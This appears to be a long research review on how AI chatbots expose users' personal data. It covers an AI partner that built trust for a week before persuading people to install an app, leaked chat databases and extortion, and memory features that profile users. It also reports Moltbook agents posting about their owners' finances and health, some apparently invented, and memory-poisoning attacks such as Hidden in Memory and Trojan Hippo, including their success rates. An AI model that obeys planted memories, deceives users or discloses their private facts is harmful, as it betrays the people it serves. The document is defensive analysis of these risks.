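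None of these experiments used stolen chats. The survey by Francia and colleagues came closest, because the workers supplied the details themselves and the emails contained facts that a web search might have missed. A chat log would contain similar facts, often more recent and more private. Private facts may be more persuasive than public ones. The illustrator knows that anyone can find her portfolio online, but she wouldn't expect a stranger to know that she has asked for more time to pay her tax.

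### Building trust over days

Some frauds take weeks of conversation. In romance baiting, a scammer poses as a friend or partner, gains the victim's trust and then recommends a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people from inside these operations, many of them trafficking survivors forced to take part.

One survivor described having to obtain "key information" in the first few conversations: the target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then decided whether the person was worth pursuing. Several of these details seem harmless and are among those people most often gave to Zhan and colleagues' chatbots. Someone's age, job and hobbies could help a scammer choose a victim and a suitable personality to adopt.

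Gressel and colleagues then tested whether a model could build this kind of trust. For seven days, 22 people exchanged text messages with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. Participants believed both partners were human, but one was an AI agent that mostly used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both followed a plan that was based on real scammers' methods but left out romance. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

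The AI partner persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people), and the human partner persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also gave the AI partner higher overall trust scores (p = 0.007). The difference was clear for emotional trust but not for perceived reliability. Participants sent most of their messages to the AI partner, and one described it as a very good listener.

The experiment shows that a model from early 2025 could keep up a friendly relationship for a week and then use the trust to get people to install an app. It can't show that models are better than real scammers, because the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and 10 of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, so some participants may simply have preferred one of them. Installing a free app is a much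 smaller commitment than investing savings. The participants also thought they had made a human friend, so the result may not apply to a chatbot that people know is software.

Real scam operations already used such models, though mainly to help their workers. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily, for example to translate messages or draft replies. None described a scam that ran entirely on AI, partly because forced labour was still cheaper, though falling AI prices make cost less of an obstacle.

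Companies would find the trust-building stage hard to detect from individual messages, because a message asking how someone's day went contains nothing to flag, even if the sender plans to ask for money next month. Gressel and colleagues ran three moderation tools on 250 artificial romance-baiting conversations, and none correctly identified the fraud. One of them caught 97.6% of artificial tax scams, which contained threats and urgent demands.

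### Leaked chats and extortion

Criminals who obtain existing chats don't need to draw out the information themselves. Chat & Ask AI, an app that claims more than 50 million users, left users' conversations exposed. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* described messages in which people asked for help with suicide notes. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) counted 300 million messages from over 25 million users, while OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026) gave 406 million records from more than 18 million users.

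The app is a "wrapper" that passes users' messages to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The exposed database was the app's own. A user might have chosen the app because it ran on a familiar model, but the model's provider couldn't protect the second copy of the messages that the app's operator held.

Companion apps have leaked more intimate material. In August 2025, researchers found that the developer Imagime Interactive had left open a server that carried live chats between users and their AI companions, according to Fox News' *AI girlfriend apps leak millions private chats*. The exposure affected 400,000 people, and it isn't known whether criminals found the server.

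A hacker stole data from the AI girlfriend site Muah.AI in September 2024. Have I Been Pwned's *Muah.AI Data Breach* lists 1.9 million email addresses alongside requests for AI-generated images, many of them sexual. BeyondMachines' *MyLovely.AI Data Breach Exposes Intimate Content and Personal Data of Users* reported that, more recently, someone claimed to be auctioning about 113,000 private prompts from MyLovely.AI, a similar service, but that the company hadn't commented.

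Thieves can also copy chats from a user's browser without breaching the chatbot company's systems. Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900k users* describes extensions that asked permission to collect anonymous data but took whole conversations. They sent these conversations and the addresses of the user's open pages to the attackers' servers about every 30 minutes.

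The reports on these large leaks confirm no case in which a criminal used the contents of leaked chats for fraud or extortion. The Muah.AI breach comes closest. Malwarebytes' *AI girlfriend site breached, user fantasies stolen* mentioned reports of active extortion attempts, but it was unclear whether the extortionists knew what people had written or had only their email addresses. Deccan Herald's *AI girlfriend site hacked, user fantasies stolen* attributed the claim of extortion attempts to a social media account.

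Extortionists can bluff with only an email address. ThaiCERT's *Data Leaked by ShinyHunters Used in Sextortion Email Scam* (2026) describes criminals who used data from ordinary company breaches to demand $2,000 in Bitcoin. They claimed to control the recipient's camera and microphone, but there was no evidence that they did. They made the threat look targeted by mentioning a company that had really been breached. An extortionist with the Muah.AI data wouldn't need to bluff, because they could quote the recipient's own words.

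The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that such cases are rare. People who are blackmailed over sexual chats have good reason to stay silent, and the illustrator would have trouble working out whether a fraudster learned of her illness from a chatbot, a clinic or a friend. But without confirmed cases, nobody can reliably estimate how often leaked chats lead to fraud. The leaks are well documented, and so is the value of personal details to fraudsters, but the link between leaked chats and fraud, though plausible, is still mostly inferred.

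### Malicious operators, compromised apps and store checks

Suppose a criminal has obtained the details that the illustrator gave her bookkeeping chatbot. If the operator built the chatbot to collect them, the transcript may show it asking for information the bookkeeping didn't need. If the operator is honest and a thief copied the database, the conversation may look normal, and reading it would not reveal the theft.

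Some attacks on legitimate apps can also change what the user sees. Oversecured's *That AI You Confide in May Be an Open Book* (2026) reported flaws in several popular companion and chatbot apps on Google Play. One flaw let any other app on the phone inject scripts into the chat. An attacker who exploited such a flaw could take advantage of trust that an honest operator had earned over months. Instructions planted in a web page or email can also make a legitimate assistant act against its user's interests.

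The remedies also differ. An honest operator can fix the flaw, delete old logs and warn the people affected. A malicious one won't, so the model's provider or the app store has to block it, and users may never learn what it collected. Neither response gets the data back, so in both cases it helps if users leave out unnecessary details.

App stores could catch some of these problems, but an app's listing is poor evidence that the store has done so. Chat & Ask AI was available from both Apple and Google. According to the OECD entry, the security firm CovertLabs found that 196 of 198 iOS apps, most of them AI-powered, had leaked user data. Oversecured found one Google Play app with the developer's OpenAI token and a private Google Cloud key in its code. A store can scan the code it distributes for exposed keys, but it would also have to test the operator's servers to find an open database.

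A store for custom chatbots, such as OpenAI's GPT Store, can find malicious instructions more easily than a phone app store can when the platform itself holds the instructions. A phone app's instructions can stay on the operator's server and change after the app has gone on sale. The chatbot store can also see which outside services a chatbot connects to and could send users' answers to. Zhan and colleagues cite research showing that third parties could collect conversations from custom GPTs and that OpenAI had struggled to enforce its privacy rules. They recommend audits that look specifically for chatbots designed to extract personal information.

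An auditor could talk to each chatbot as an invented user and compare its questions with its stated purpose. A tax helper needs to know the illustrator's income but not the name of her first school. This method would probably catch the direct chatbot quickly, but the reciprocal one would be harder to catch, because its questions seemed as relevant to users as the benign chatbot's.

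## How memory builds a lasting profile

An auditor who read the illustrator's chats one at a time might find nothing wrong. In one she asks for more time to pay her tax, in another about white ink, and in a third she plans a working day around the school run. An assistant with persistent memory can combine all three, and a thief or an insurer could learn much more from the combined record than from any single chat. Memory can also change what she says next, because people respond to what an assistant already assumes about them.

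### How products write and use memories

Memory software has to select what to save, reconcile it with older entries, retrieve entries for a new chat and use them in replies. ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, did little reconciling. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026), it saved memories only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Users had to update the entries themselves, so many went out of date or contradicted each other. Thurrott's *OpenAI is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works* quotes OpenAI's example of a user with one memory about training for a marathon and another about a sprained ankle.

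In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that goes through past chats and picks out things to remember. It supplemented the saved list for about a year. In June 2026 the company began rolling out a more capable version, starting with paying customers in the US. It combines information from many conversations and updates it over time. In OpenAI's example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that the user went there in July 2026.

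The announcement doesn't explain how ChatGPT chooses which memories to use in a chat. Early research systems searched for stored entries that resembled the user's message. According to *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), a simpler method became popular once models could read longer texts. This method puts the stored memories before the conversation as plain text, so the illustrator's diagnosis is in the context window even when she asks for a soup recipe, and the model has to work out that it's irrelevant.

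Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but the summary may be incomplete. A forum reply to chiemi_baba's *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?* paraphrases OpenAI's guidance that some details may not appear because they are less relevant or not appropriate to show there. If the summary leaves out the illustrator's illness, ChatGPT may still remember it. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* describes another feature that shows the information behind a personalised answer and lets the user edit or delete it. This may be a better way to find an unwanted memory, although ChatGPT will already have used it by then.

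OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* tells users who want to remove a fact completely to look for it in the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, stored files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

OpenAI judges memory by whether ChatGPT carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and stays current. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* lists the company's scores, which rose between 2025 and 2026 from 67.9% to 82.8% for factual recall, from 55.3% to 71.3% for adherence to preferences and from 52.2% to 75.1% for long-term accuracy. None of these scores directly measures whether ChatGPT leaves out a remembered fact that doesn't belong in a reply. Users have to identify a subject themselves before they can tell ChatGPT not to bring it up.

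### What ChatGPT saved about its users

ChatGPT's data exports used to include saved memories, which let outsiders compare them with the conversations they came from. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, did this with 179,057 conversations donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. These were apparently the same donors whose age, gender and country Zaman and Garimella tried to infer. Llama 3.3 read each user's messages and found personal health data in 21.31% of the conversations. (The paper's breakdown by gender adds up to slightly fewer, about 21.1%.)

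The definition of health data was broad. In about 40% of these conversations, the main disclosure was an age, gender or occupation that the user gave as background to a health question. Another quarter were mainly about habits such as diet, exercise and sleep, and 16% were about active symptoms. The model attributed symptoms to the user unless they said otherwise, so a question about a partner's rash could count if the user didn't say whose it was. Two researchers checked 200 of the model's classifications and judged 94% correct.

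The saved memories consisted of 7,051 entries from 766 users. The model found health disclosures in 2,899 entries, or 41%, but this figure is doubtful because the model also gave 5,760 entries the lowest risk score, which it was instructed to use only for text that was general or contained no personal health data. Only 1,291 entries, or 18%, scored higher, so many of the 2,899 were probably plain facts such as someone's age or job.

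Zaman and Hoque also checked whether users had asked ChatGPT to save these entries. They searched the user's message just before each entry for phrases such as "remember this" in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu. To allow for typing errors and varied spellings, the software also accepted phrases at least 80% similar. The researchers chose this threshold after reading 200 messages, because with a looser one the software mistook questions such as "do you remember the news?" for commands. It found an explicit request before 4.64% of the entries, and the researchers counted the other 95.36% as automatic.

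This method could miss requests made several messages earlier, phrased like "from now on, call me Sam", or written in Nigerian languages such as Hausa, which the phrase list didn't cover. But even if the software had missed two requests for every one it found, 86% of the entries would still have been automatic.

The paper argues that this contradicts OpenAI's claim that users control what ChatGPT remembers. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* does describe saved memories as details that users have "explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember", but an OpenAI page reproduced in the paper's appendix says that ChatGPT may save details without a request. Some of the saved entries described addiction treatment and depression, which conflicts more clearly with another statement in the appendix, that OpenAI trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information on its own initiative.

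Saved entries can also make a passing problem look permanent. One entry recorded that a user "experiences a persistent dry cough", although the conversation was about a temporary illness. (The researchers replaced identifying details in their examples with invented ones.) The researchers argue that memory selectively turns passing symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits. Their examples show that this can happen, but they didn't count how often it does, and their totals are not evidence that memory overrepresents illness. Symptoms made up 4.3% of the health-related entries, compared with 16.0% of the health-related conversations. The share with a high or extreme privacy risk was almost identical in the entries (3.63%) and the conversations (3.62%).

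The donors exported their data in February 2026, before the new version of dreaming was released. That version might handle a cough better by changing "has a cough" to "had a cough in February", but it would still keep a record of the illness. By September 2026, ChatGPT showed a summary by default instead of separate entries. Zaman and Hoque could no longer find the entries in its data exports, so outsiders would have trouble repeating the study on the new system.

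### How one remembered detail leads to another

*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) tested whether memory changes what people go on to say. Claude Sonnet 5 simulated 300 users, each with the characteristics of a real respondent to a US Census Bureau survey. The researchers knew 24 attributes of each user, including age, income, disability and citizenship. Each user brought 80 requests to an assistant, one per session, in sessions of up to 10 exchanges. Four models took turns as the assistant.

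After each session, the assistant's model wrote a summary and added it to a record. The assistant could read this record during later sessions in only one of the experiment's two versions. In both versions, the users made the same requests, and after every fifth session the model read the whole record and guessed all 24 attributes. Any difference in the guesses between versions therefore had to come from how memory had changed the conversations.

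Kaneko and colleagues call their measure **empirical leakage**. It is the weighted share of attributes that the model guesses correctly:

Leak(s) = (1/N) × Σₚ Σₐ wₐ × 1[ŷₚₐ(s) = yₚₐ]

N is the number of users, yₚₐ is the true value of attribute a for user p, and ŷₚₐ(s) is the model's guess after session s. 1[…] equals 1 if the guess is correct and 0 if it is wrong or the model answers "undetermined". The weights wₐ add up to 1, and attributes that overlap with others, such as household income and personal income, get smaller weights. If none of the attributes overlapped, each would have a weight of 1/24 and leakage would be the percentage of correct guesses.

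Leakage after 80 sessions was higher with memory for all four models:

| Assistant's model | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 56% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 57% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 60% | 55% |

The average difference is six percentage points, or very roughly one and a half attributes per user. Most of the leakage occurred even without memory, because 80 summaries reveal a lot and guessing the most common answer is often right. The difference also took time to appear. Conversations with memory were shorter, and with Qwen, the record with memory revealed less than the one without for about the first half of the sessions. A thief with a better model would learn more, with or without memory. When Gemini 3.1 Pro read the same records, average leakage was 66.3% with memory and 58.5% without.

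Kaneko and colleagues trace the difference to a loop. For example, the assistant's summary records that the illustrator plans her work around the school run. Three weeks later, the assistant suggests that she do her invoices while her children are at school. She agrees, and adds that they are six and nine and finish school at three. The next summary records two children and their ages, which the assistant can use in later replies. The assistant never asked whether she had children. Its suggestion was a **presupposition**, which here means a reply that fits only if something about the user is true.

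The results fit this sequence. In the opening message of a session, simulated users stated an attribute outright about as often when the assistant had memory (21.2% of messages) as when it didn't (20.5%). After the assistant had replied, they did so in 18.5% of messages with memory and 12.1% without. These figures count only value-level disclosures, where the user gives the value itself (such as "I'm married") rather than a range or a hint.

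Users disclosed more when the assistant had memory, even though it asked fewer open questions about them (in 10.7% of replies, compared with 14.2% without memory). With memory, 38.1% of its replies mentioned or assumed something about the user that came only from an earlier session. Users confirmed 28% of these mentions and let about two-thirds pass without confirming or correcting them. Most of the extra disclosures specified an attribute the user had already hinted at, and few revealed a new one.

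To check the cause, the researchers removed only the parts of the assistant's replies that mentioned the user's attributes, then regenerated the user's next message. The share of these messages that stated an attribute fell from 20.3% to 16.8%. With replies written without access to memory, the share was 15.9%, so the mentions accounted for most of the effect. Here the assistant repeats the user's own information and the user adds to it, whereas in the reciprocity Moon and Lee studied, the computer offered information about itself.

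The researchers also ran a pilot with eight people, who each had 30 sessions about matters in their own lives. Memory was on for five sessions, off for the next five, and so on. The researchers told participants not to state any of eight attributes directly. Even so, the model correctly inferred 31 attributes for the first time in sessions with memory, compared with seven in sessions without it. The count was higher with memory for every participant (p = 0.004). For seven of them, the model correctly inferred at least one attribute that they couldn't recall stating. The pilot supports the direction of the effect, but eight people are too few to show how large it would be among the public.

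### Testing whether the loop reinforces itself

The assistant's mention of the illustrator's children might affect only her next message. Or her answer might lead to a more detailed memory, which leads to more mentions and more answers. Kaneko and colleagues tested this by continuing the simulated conversations for ten sessions after session 40, while a model edited the assistant's replies. The model removed every mention of a random group of attributes and left mentions of another group in place for comparison.

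The earlier experiment with single replies supplied a prediction. Removing 1,000 mentions had prevented about 5.1 first-time disclosures in the users' next messages. In the ten sessions, the editing removed about 1.8 mentions per attribute. If each mention affected only the next message, the expected reduction per 1,000 attributes would be:

1.8 × 5.1 ≈ 9.2

There were 37 first-time disclosures per 1,000 attributes in the edited group and 58 in the untouched group. The difference of 21 is about 2.3 times the predicted difference. Over the first five sessions, the difference was only 1.6 times the prediction, so the extra effect grew with time, as expected if one mention leads to others.

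In a third group, the model removed direct statements and requests for confirmation but left presuppositions in place. Disclosures fell to 50, a smaller reduction than in the fully edited group. An assistant that stopped saying "you have two children" but kept planning around them would therefore prevent only some of the disclosures.

### Why correcting or refusing also gives something away

Suppose the illustrator has no children and was collecting her niece from school. She reveals this if she corrects the assistant, but if she ignores the mistake because she only wants help with her invoices, the mistake may stay in the record.

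Only 3% of the assistant's replies in the simulation repeated an incorrect attribute from an earlier session. Users corrected 31% of these errors and ignored most of the others. Of the errors they ignored, 65% appeared in the session's summary, even though the model had instructions to record only what the user had said. At the next check, the model guessed the same wrong value for 46% of all the errors that users had ignored.

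Declining to discuss a subject can also reveal information about a user. The researchers studied this in conversations where simulated users were told not to state their attributes and a filter rejected messages that did. When the assistant mentioned health insurance, users without it declined to discuss it 21% of the time, compared with 7% for users who had it. If 1,000 people each heard such a mention once, and 100 of them were uninsured, about 21 uninsured people and 63 insured people would decline. A refusal would raise the chance that someone is uninsured from 10% to 25%, but most people who refused would have insurance.

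The models' guesses shifted in the same way. After a refusal, they correctly identified 41% of uninsured users, up from 27% without one, but only 71% of insured users, down from 90%. Refusing therefore exposed some uninsured users and led the models to false conclusions about some insured ones. The researchers found the same pattern for citizenship, disability, unemployment and low income.

This part of the study is the hardest to apply to real people, because the characters' sense of what was sensitive came from Claude and the researchers didn't assign refusals at random. Someone who declines every personal question reveals much less by declining one about insurance than someone who usually answers.

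### Remedies for the loop

Kaneko and colleagues compared five remedies, using Qwen and DeepSeek as the assistant:

- The direct filter rejected user messages that stated an attribute, and the simulated user wrote them again.
- The strict filter also rejected hints. It needed to know the user's true attributes, so it serves as a benchmark and couldn't work in a real product.
- A model rewrote the user's messages to remove clues before the assistant saw them.
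- A model rewrote the summaries to remove clues before storing them.
- An instruction told the assistant not to state, presuppose or ask about the listed attributes unless the user raised them in that conversation.

Another model rated the replies out of five for helpfulness and for coherence, which meant consistency with what the user had said in earlier sessions.

| Condition | Leakage | Helpfulness | Coherence |
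|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Memory, no remedy | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Direct filter | 53% | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Strict filter | 47% | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Rewriting user messages | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Rewriting summaries | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Instruction to the assistant | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 |

The instruction kept most of the benefit of memory and reduced leakage to the level seen without memory. To use it, a provider only has to add a paragraph to the system prompt. Kaneko and colleagues conclude that the assistant's reply is the best place to break the loop.

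That conclusion depends on how much quality a user would give up for privacy. Rewriting the messages or the summaries reduced leakage further, and a user who most fears a stolen record might accept less coherent replies in return. The instruction also does nothing about what users volunteer, so a reader of the record could still infer more than half of the attributes.

The instruction worked about as well with two other kinds of memory, one that updates individual facts and one that retrieves only the five most relevant summaries. With retrieval, the assistant also has fewer old details to repeat because it reads less of the record. In a version of the experiment with a different model playing the users, Qwen's leakage was 51% without memory, 57% with retrieval and 62% when it could read every summary. The instruction's effect on leakage wasn't statistically significant when Kimi K3, a stronger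 model, read Qwen's records.

### Remembered facts in messages to other people

In the loop, the assistant repeats facts to the person they came from. In the illustrator's client pitch, it mentioned her MS in a message to someone else. *CIMemories*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, tests how often models reveal remembered facts to other people in this way.

Mireshghallah and colleagues invented ten people with an average of 147 attributes each, and gave each person about 45 tasks, such as applying for a bank loan. GPT-5 labelled which attributes were necessary for each task and which were inappropriate. It did this from three viewpoints (strict about privacy, pragmatic and unconcerned), and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. This leaves out borderline cases, perhaps including whether the illustrator should mention her illness to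 the tax office.

The researchers gave each model a person's memories in the format ChatGPT used in September 2025 and had it attempt each task five times. The violation rate is the share of attributes that the model revealed at least once in a task where they were inappropriate. Completeness is the average share of necessary attributes that it included. Both measures are needed because a model could avoid every violation by leaving out all personal information.

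| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

A violation rate of 25.1% doesn't mean that a quarter of GPT-5's messages revealed something inappropriate. The rate was only 0.1% after one task. It reached 9.6% after 40 tasks, and 25.1% when the model tried each of them five times. Small risks add up in this way. If a detail had a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in any one message, independently of the others, its chance of appearing at least once in 200 messages would be about 18%:

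1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

The cumulative figure is the relevant one for the illustrator, who can't take back a diagnosis after a client has read it.

Models were better at choosing which subject to share information about than at choosing which details within it to share. In messages to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 81.7% of the necessary financial facts, but over five attempts it also revealed 14.3% of the unnecessary ones. Telling models to protect privacy didn't solve this, because they tended to share either everything or nothing.

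Kaneko and colleagues had more success with an instruction because their assistant was talking to the user. Such an assistant could avoid mentioning the illustrator's income without losing much, since she already knows it. A letter to the tax office has to state her income but leave out her husband, and a general rule against personal details doesn't distinguish between the two.

GPT-5 may have had an advantage, as it supplied the labels for its own test. The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used the same benchmark and found that further training for helpfulness can make a model worse at telling necessary memories from inappropriate ones, such as an inheritance dispute when the task is a visa application. How a product organises memory might also matter. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*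 (2026) points out that such tests present memories as a flat list, whereas a product could group them by subject.

### Agents that post about their owners

An agent with access to social media can reveal its owner's personal information publicly, whereas a client pitch reveals it to only one recipient. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Its agents run on OpenClaw, free software for setting up an assistant that remembers conversations with its owner and can use files on the owner's computer. An agent that drafts its owner's emails can also write posts on Moltbook without the owner approving each one.

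*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 44,588 posts from the site's first week, written by 10,659 agents linked to their owners' Twitter accounts. Claude Haiku searched the posts for personal information about the owners that wasn't in the agents' public profiles. It confidently identified some in 14.0% of posts, and 34.6% of agents had written at least one such post.

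The researchers checked 376 of these posts and found that 12.0% were false alarms. They also left out posts the model was less certain about, although it was correct on 59% of those they checked. The true share of posts is therefore probably higher than 14.0%.

Most of the information was fairly mild. Of the posts that disclosed something, 75.5% mentioned the owner's work, 27.2% their location, 12.2% their finances and 2.4% their health. Some posts disclosed much more serious information, describing an owner's illnesses or courts seizing their bank accounts.

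Some owners may have wanted their agents to talk about them. Luo and colleagues doubt that this explains all the disclosures, because 47.4% of the posts were negative or mocking in tone. This is weak evidence, since a post about debt or illness is likely to sound negative even if the owner approved of it. The researchers also describe three agents that revealed health or legal problems their owners had never mentioned on Twitter, but acknowledge that the agents may have made these up.

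Agents that wrote more like their owners were slightly more likely to disclose information about those owners. A one-standard-deviation increase in similarity, measured across 43 features of topic, values, mood and style, was associated with a 1.32 percentage point increase in the chance of a disclosure. Luo and colleagues suggest that both the similarity and the disclosures come from what agents pick up in everyday use. But they couldn't see the agents' memories or private setup files, and owners who described their job and city in a setup file could have produced the same pattern.

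## How attackers poison memory

An assistant's memory can hold things about a user that the user never said. In Kaneko and colleagues' simulation, some wrong guesses stayed in the record because nobody corrected them. In memory poisoning, an attacker deliberately adds such errors or hostile instructions.

An ordinary prompt injection usually stops working when the conversation ends. The threat analyst David Kasabji points out that a poisoned memory may take effect weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with (quoted in O'Flaherty, 2026, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*). By then the illustrator might have forgotten the web page or email that caused it.

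### Why planted text passes for the user's own

An assistant that collects personal facts has to determine whose facts they are. Suppose the illustrator asks for a summary of an article about tax software. The context window then holds both her request and the article, and the memory software searches both for preferences to save. If someone has written part of the article to resemble a user's preference, the assistant may save that she prefers a certain product. The planted entry looks just like the one recording that she is a freelance illustrator.

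Summarising can hide where a memory entry came from. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes an assistant that rewrites a web page in its own words before saving it, so the note reads like the assistant's own memory. Many systems later retrieve memories by ranking how closely they resemble the user's message. *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out that this ranking does not account for whether the source was trustworthy.

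Piet and colleagues explain that saved entries also gain authority because memory software typically puts them into the system prompt, which developers train models to trust more than the contents of an email. Defences that check incoming email for commands may therefore miss the same text when the software loads it from memory.

Many false memories contain no command for a filter to detect. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security firm Forcepoint in which hidden text on a web page names a company as the official provider of emergency travel bookings. When the user's flight is cancelled a month later, the assistant recommends that company. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a filter caught about 83% of a set of prompt injections but refused none of 360 false memories.

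The planted statement can be true. *Is it my preference?* (2026) describes an attack through social platforms in which one agent posts its user's real preference, and another agent reads the post and saves the preference as its own user's. A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with the post, because the error arises only when the second agent attributes the preference to the wrong person.

Saving less would reduce the risk of poisoning but also make memory less useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving memories aggressively helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

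### Three conditions for success

In May 2026, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested attackers who could tamper with a document but couldn't open the user's memory or take part in later conversations. Such an attack succeeds only if three things happen:

- The assistant writes the false entry to memory.
- The memory system retrieves the entry in a later conversation.
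- The assistant acts on the entry instead of ignoring it.

The chance of success is the product of three probabilities:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

For attempts to change what GPT-5.5 said in a related conversation, the paper's figures for the three stages give:

0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50

GPT-5.5 saved the false entry 99.8% of the time, but the full attack would work only about half the time. The second figure is an estimate because the researchers measured the stages on different sets of examples.

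The writing test used 700 pairs of a document and a false memory the attacker wanted to plant. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings and computer code. In 500 pairs, the false memory was meant to change what the assistant said, for example by inventing a preference. In the other 200, it was meant to change how the assistant used its tools. A model judged whether the saved entry kept the attacker's meaning.

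The table shows results for assistants that wrote their own memories. The "acted on" columns cover later conversations on a related subject in which the model could see the false entry.

| Model | Speech: written | Speech: acted on | Actions: written | Actions: acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 42% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 54% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 69% | 6.5% | 60% |
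| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 83% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 85% | 88.5% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved the fewest false entries and was more likely than the others to refuse openly, but it was more likely than either GPT model to let a false preference affect what it said. Multiplying the rates for the three stages gives about 40% for Claude and 39% for GPT-5.4, so Claude's caution in saving memories gave it no overall advantage over GPT-5.4 on these attacks. Its advantage was much clearer for actions, where the same calculation gives about 4% for Claude.

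Some of the differences came from the software around the model. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false entries when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude's or Gemini's software. Using a separate program to choose what to save reduced the rate of saving false preferences and beliefs from 99.8% to 75.0% for GPT-5.5, and from 64.2% to 13.6% for Claude.

The subject of the later conversation made an even larger difference. When a separate model chose which memories to retrieve, it retrieved the false preferences and beliefs in 90% to 95% of related conversations but only 3% to 8% of unrelated ones. It would probably retrieve a false entry about tax software when the illustrator returned to her accounts, but not while she asked about watercolours.

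### Why the researchers separated the stages

For the later stages, Pulipaka and colleagues put false entries into memory themselves, alongside harmless ones. They wanted to find out where attacks failed, because a model that refuses to save a false entry needs different improvements from one that saves it and then trusts it too much. They also needed enough examples to compare models fairly. Claude saved fewer than 20 of the 200 entries about actions, too few to estimate how often it acted on them.

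In one of the paper's headline results, models took the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of tests. This is easy to misread because the figure applies only once the false entry has reached the model. Claude would rarely have received the entry without the researchers' help.

The paper separately reports results for the complete sequence. With one attack and a separate model retrieving memories, the attacker changed what the assistant said in 41.0% to 73.9% of related tests and what it did in 3.0% to 66.0%, depending on the model. In unrelated conversations, the attack changed what the assistant said in at most 1% of tests and what it did in at most 5%.

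The researchers also took some attacks that had already worked in the laboratory and tried them on the companies' own websites. The false entry reached memory in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. These results show that real products can save false memories, but because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked, they don't show how often a new attack would succeed.

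Telling assistants not to save memories from outside documents helped some models much more than others. With the best version of this instruction, the rate of saving false preferences and beliefs fell to zero on Claude and 6.2% on Kimi. An attack adapted to this defence left Claude's rate at zero but raised Kimi's to 64.6%. Testing only the original attack would have made Kimi look much safer than it was.

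### Trojan Hippo and the theft of disclosures

A false preference might lead the illustrator to buy the wrong tax software. In Trojan Hippo, the two-stage email attack introduced earlier, the attacker tries to steal what she tells the assistant. The attacker doesn't need to elicit this information, because she has her own reasons for discussing her taxes.

Piet and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated email assistant, with user messages about finance, health, law, tax and identity documents. One message gave an income, savings and a loan balance, while another listed illnesses and medicines. They used software to refine an attack email in a practice environment for each combination of subject and memory design. They then tried each finished email on four new cases, or 20 per memory design.

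They compared four memory designs:

- **An explicit list.** The assistant adds entries with a memory tool and sees the whole list each time the user sends a message.
- **Extracted facts.** A separate model picks facts out of each conversation, and software retrieves the ones closest to the user's latest message. The researchers used Mem0, a popular free program.
- **Searchable transcripts.** Software cuts past conversations into short passages and retrieves the closest matches.
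- **A running history.** The model reads the past conversations themselves, and the oldest text drops out when the context window is full.

The table shows how often the attack succeeded when 100 harmless sessions separated the malicious email from the sensitive message.

| Memory design | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit list | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Extracted facts | 80% | 85% | 0% |
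| Searchable transcripts | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Running history | 100% | 60% | 35% |

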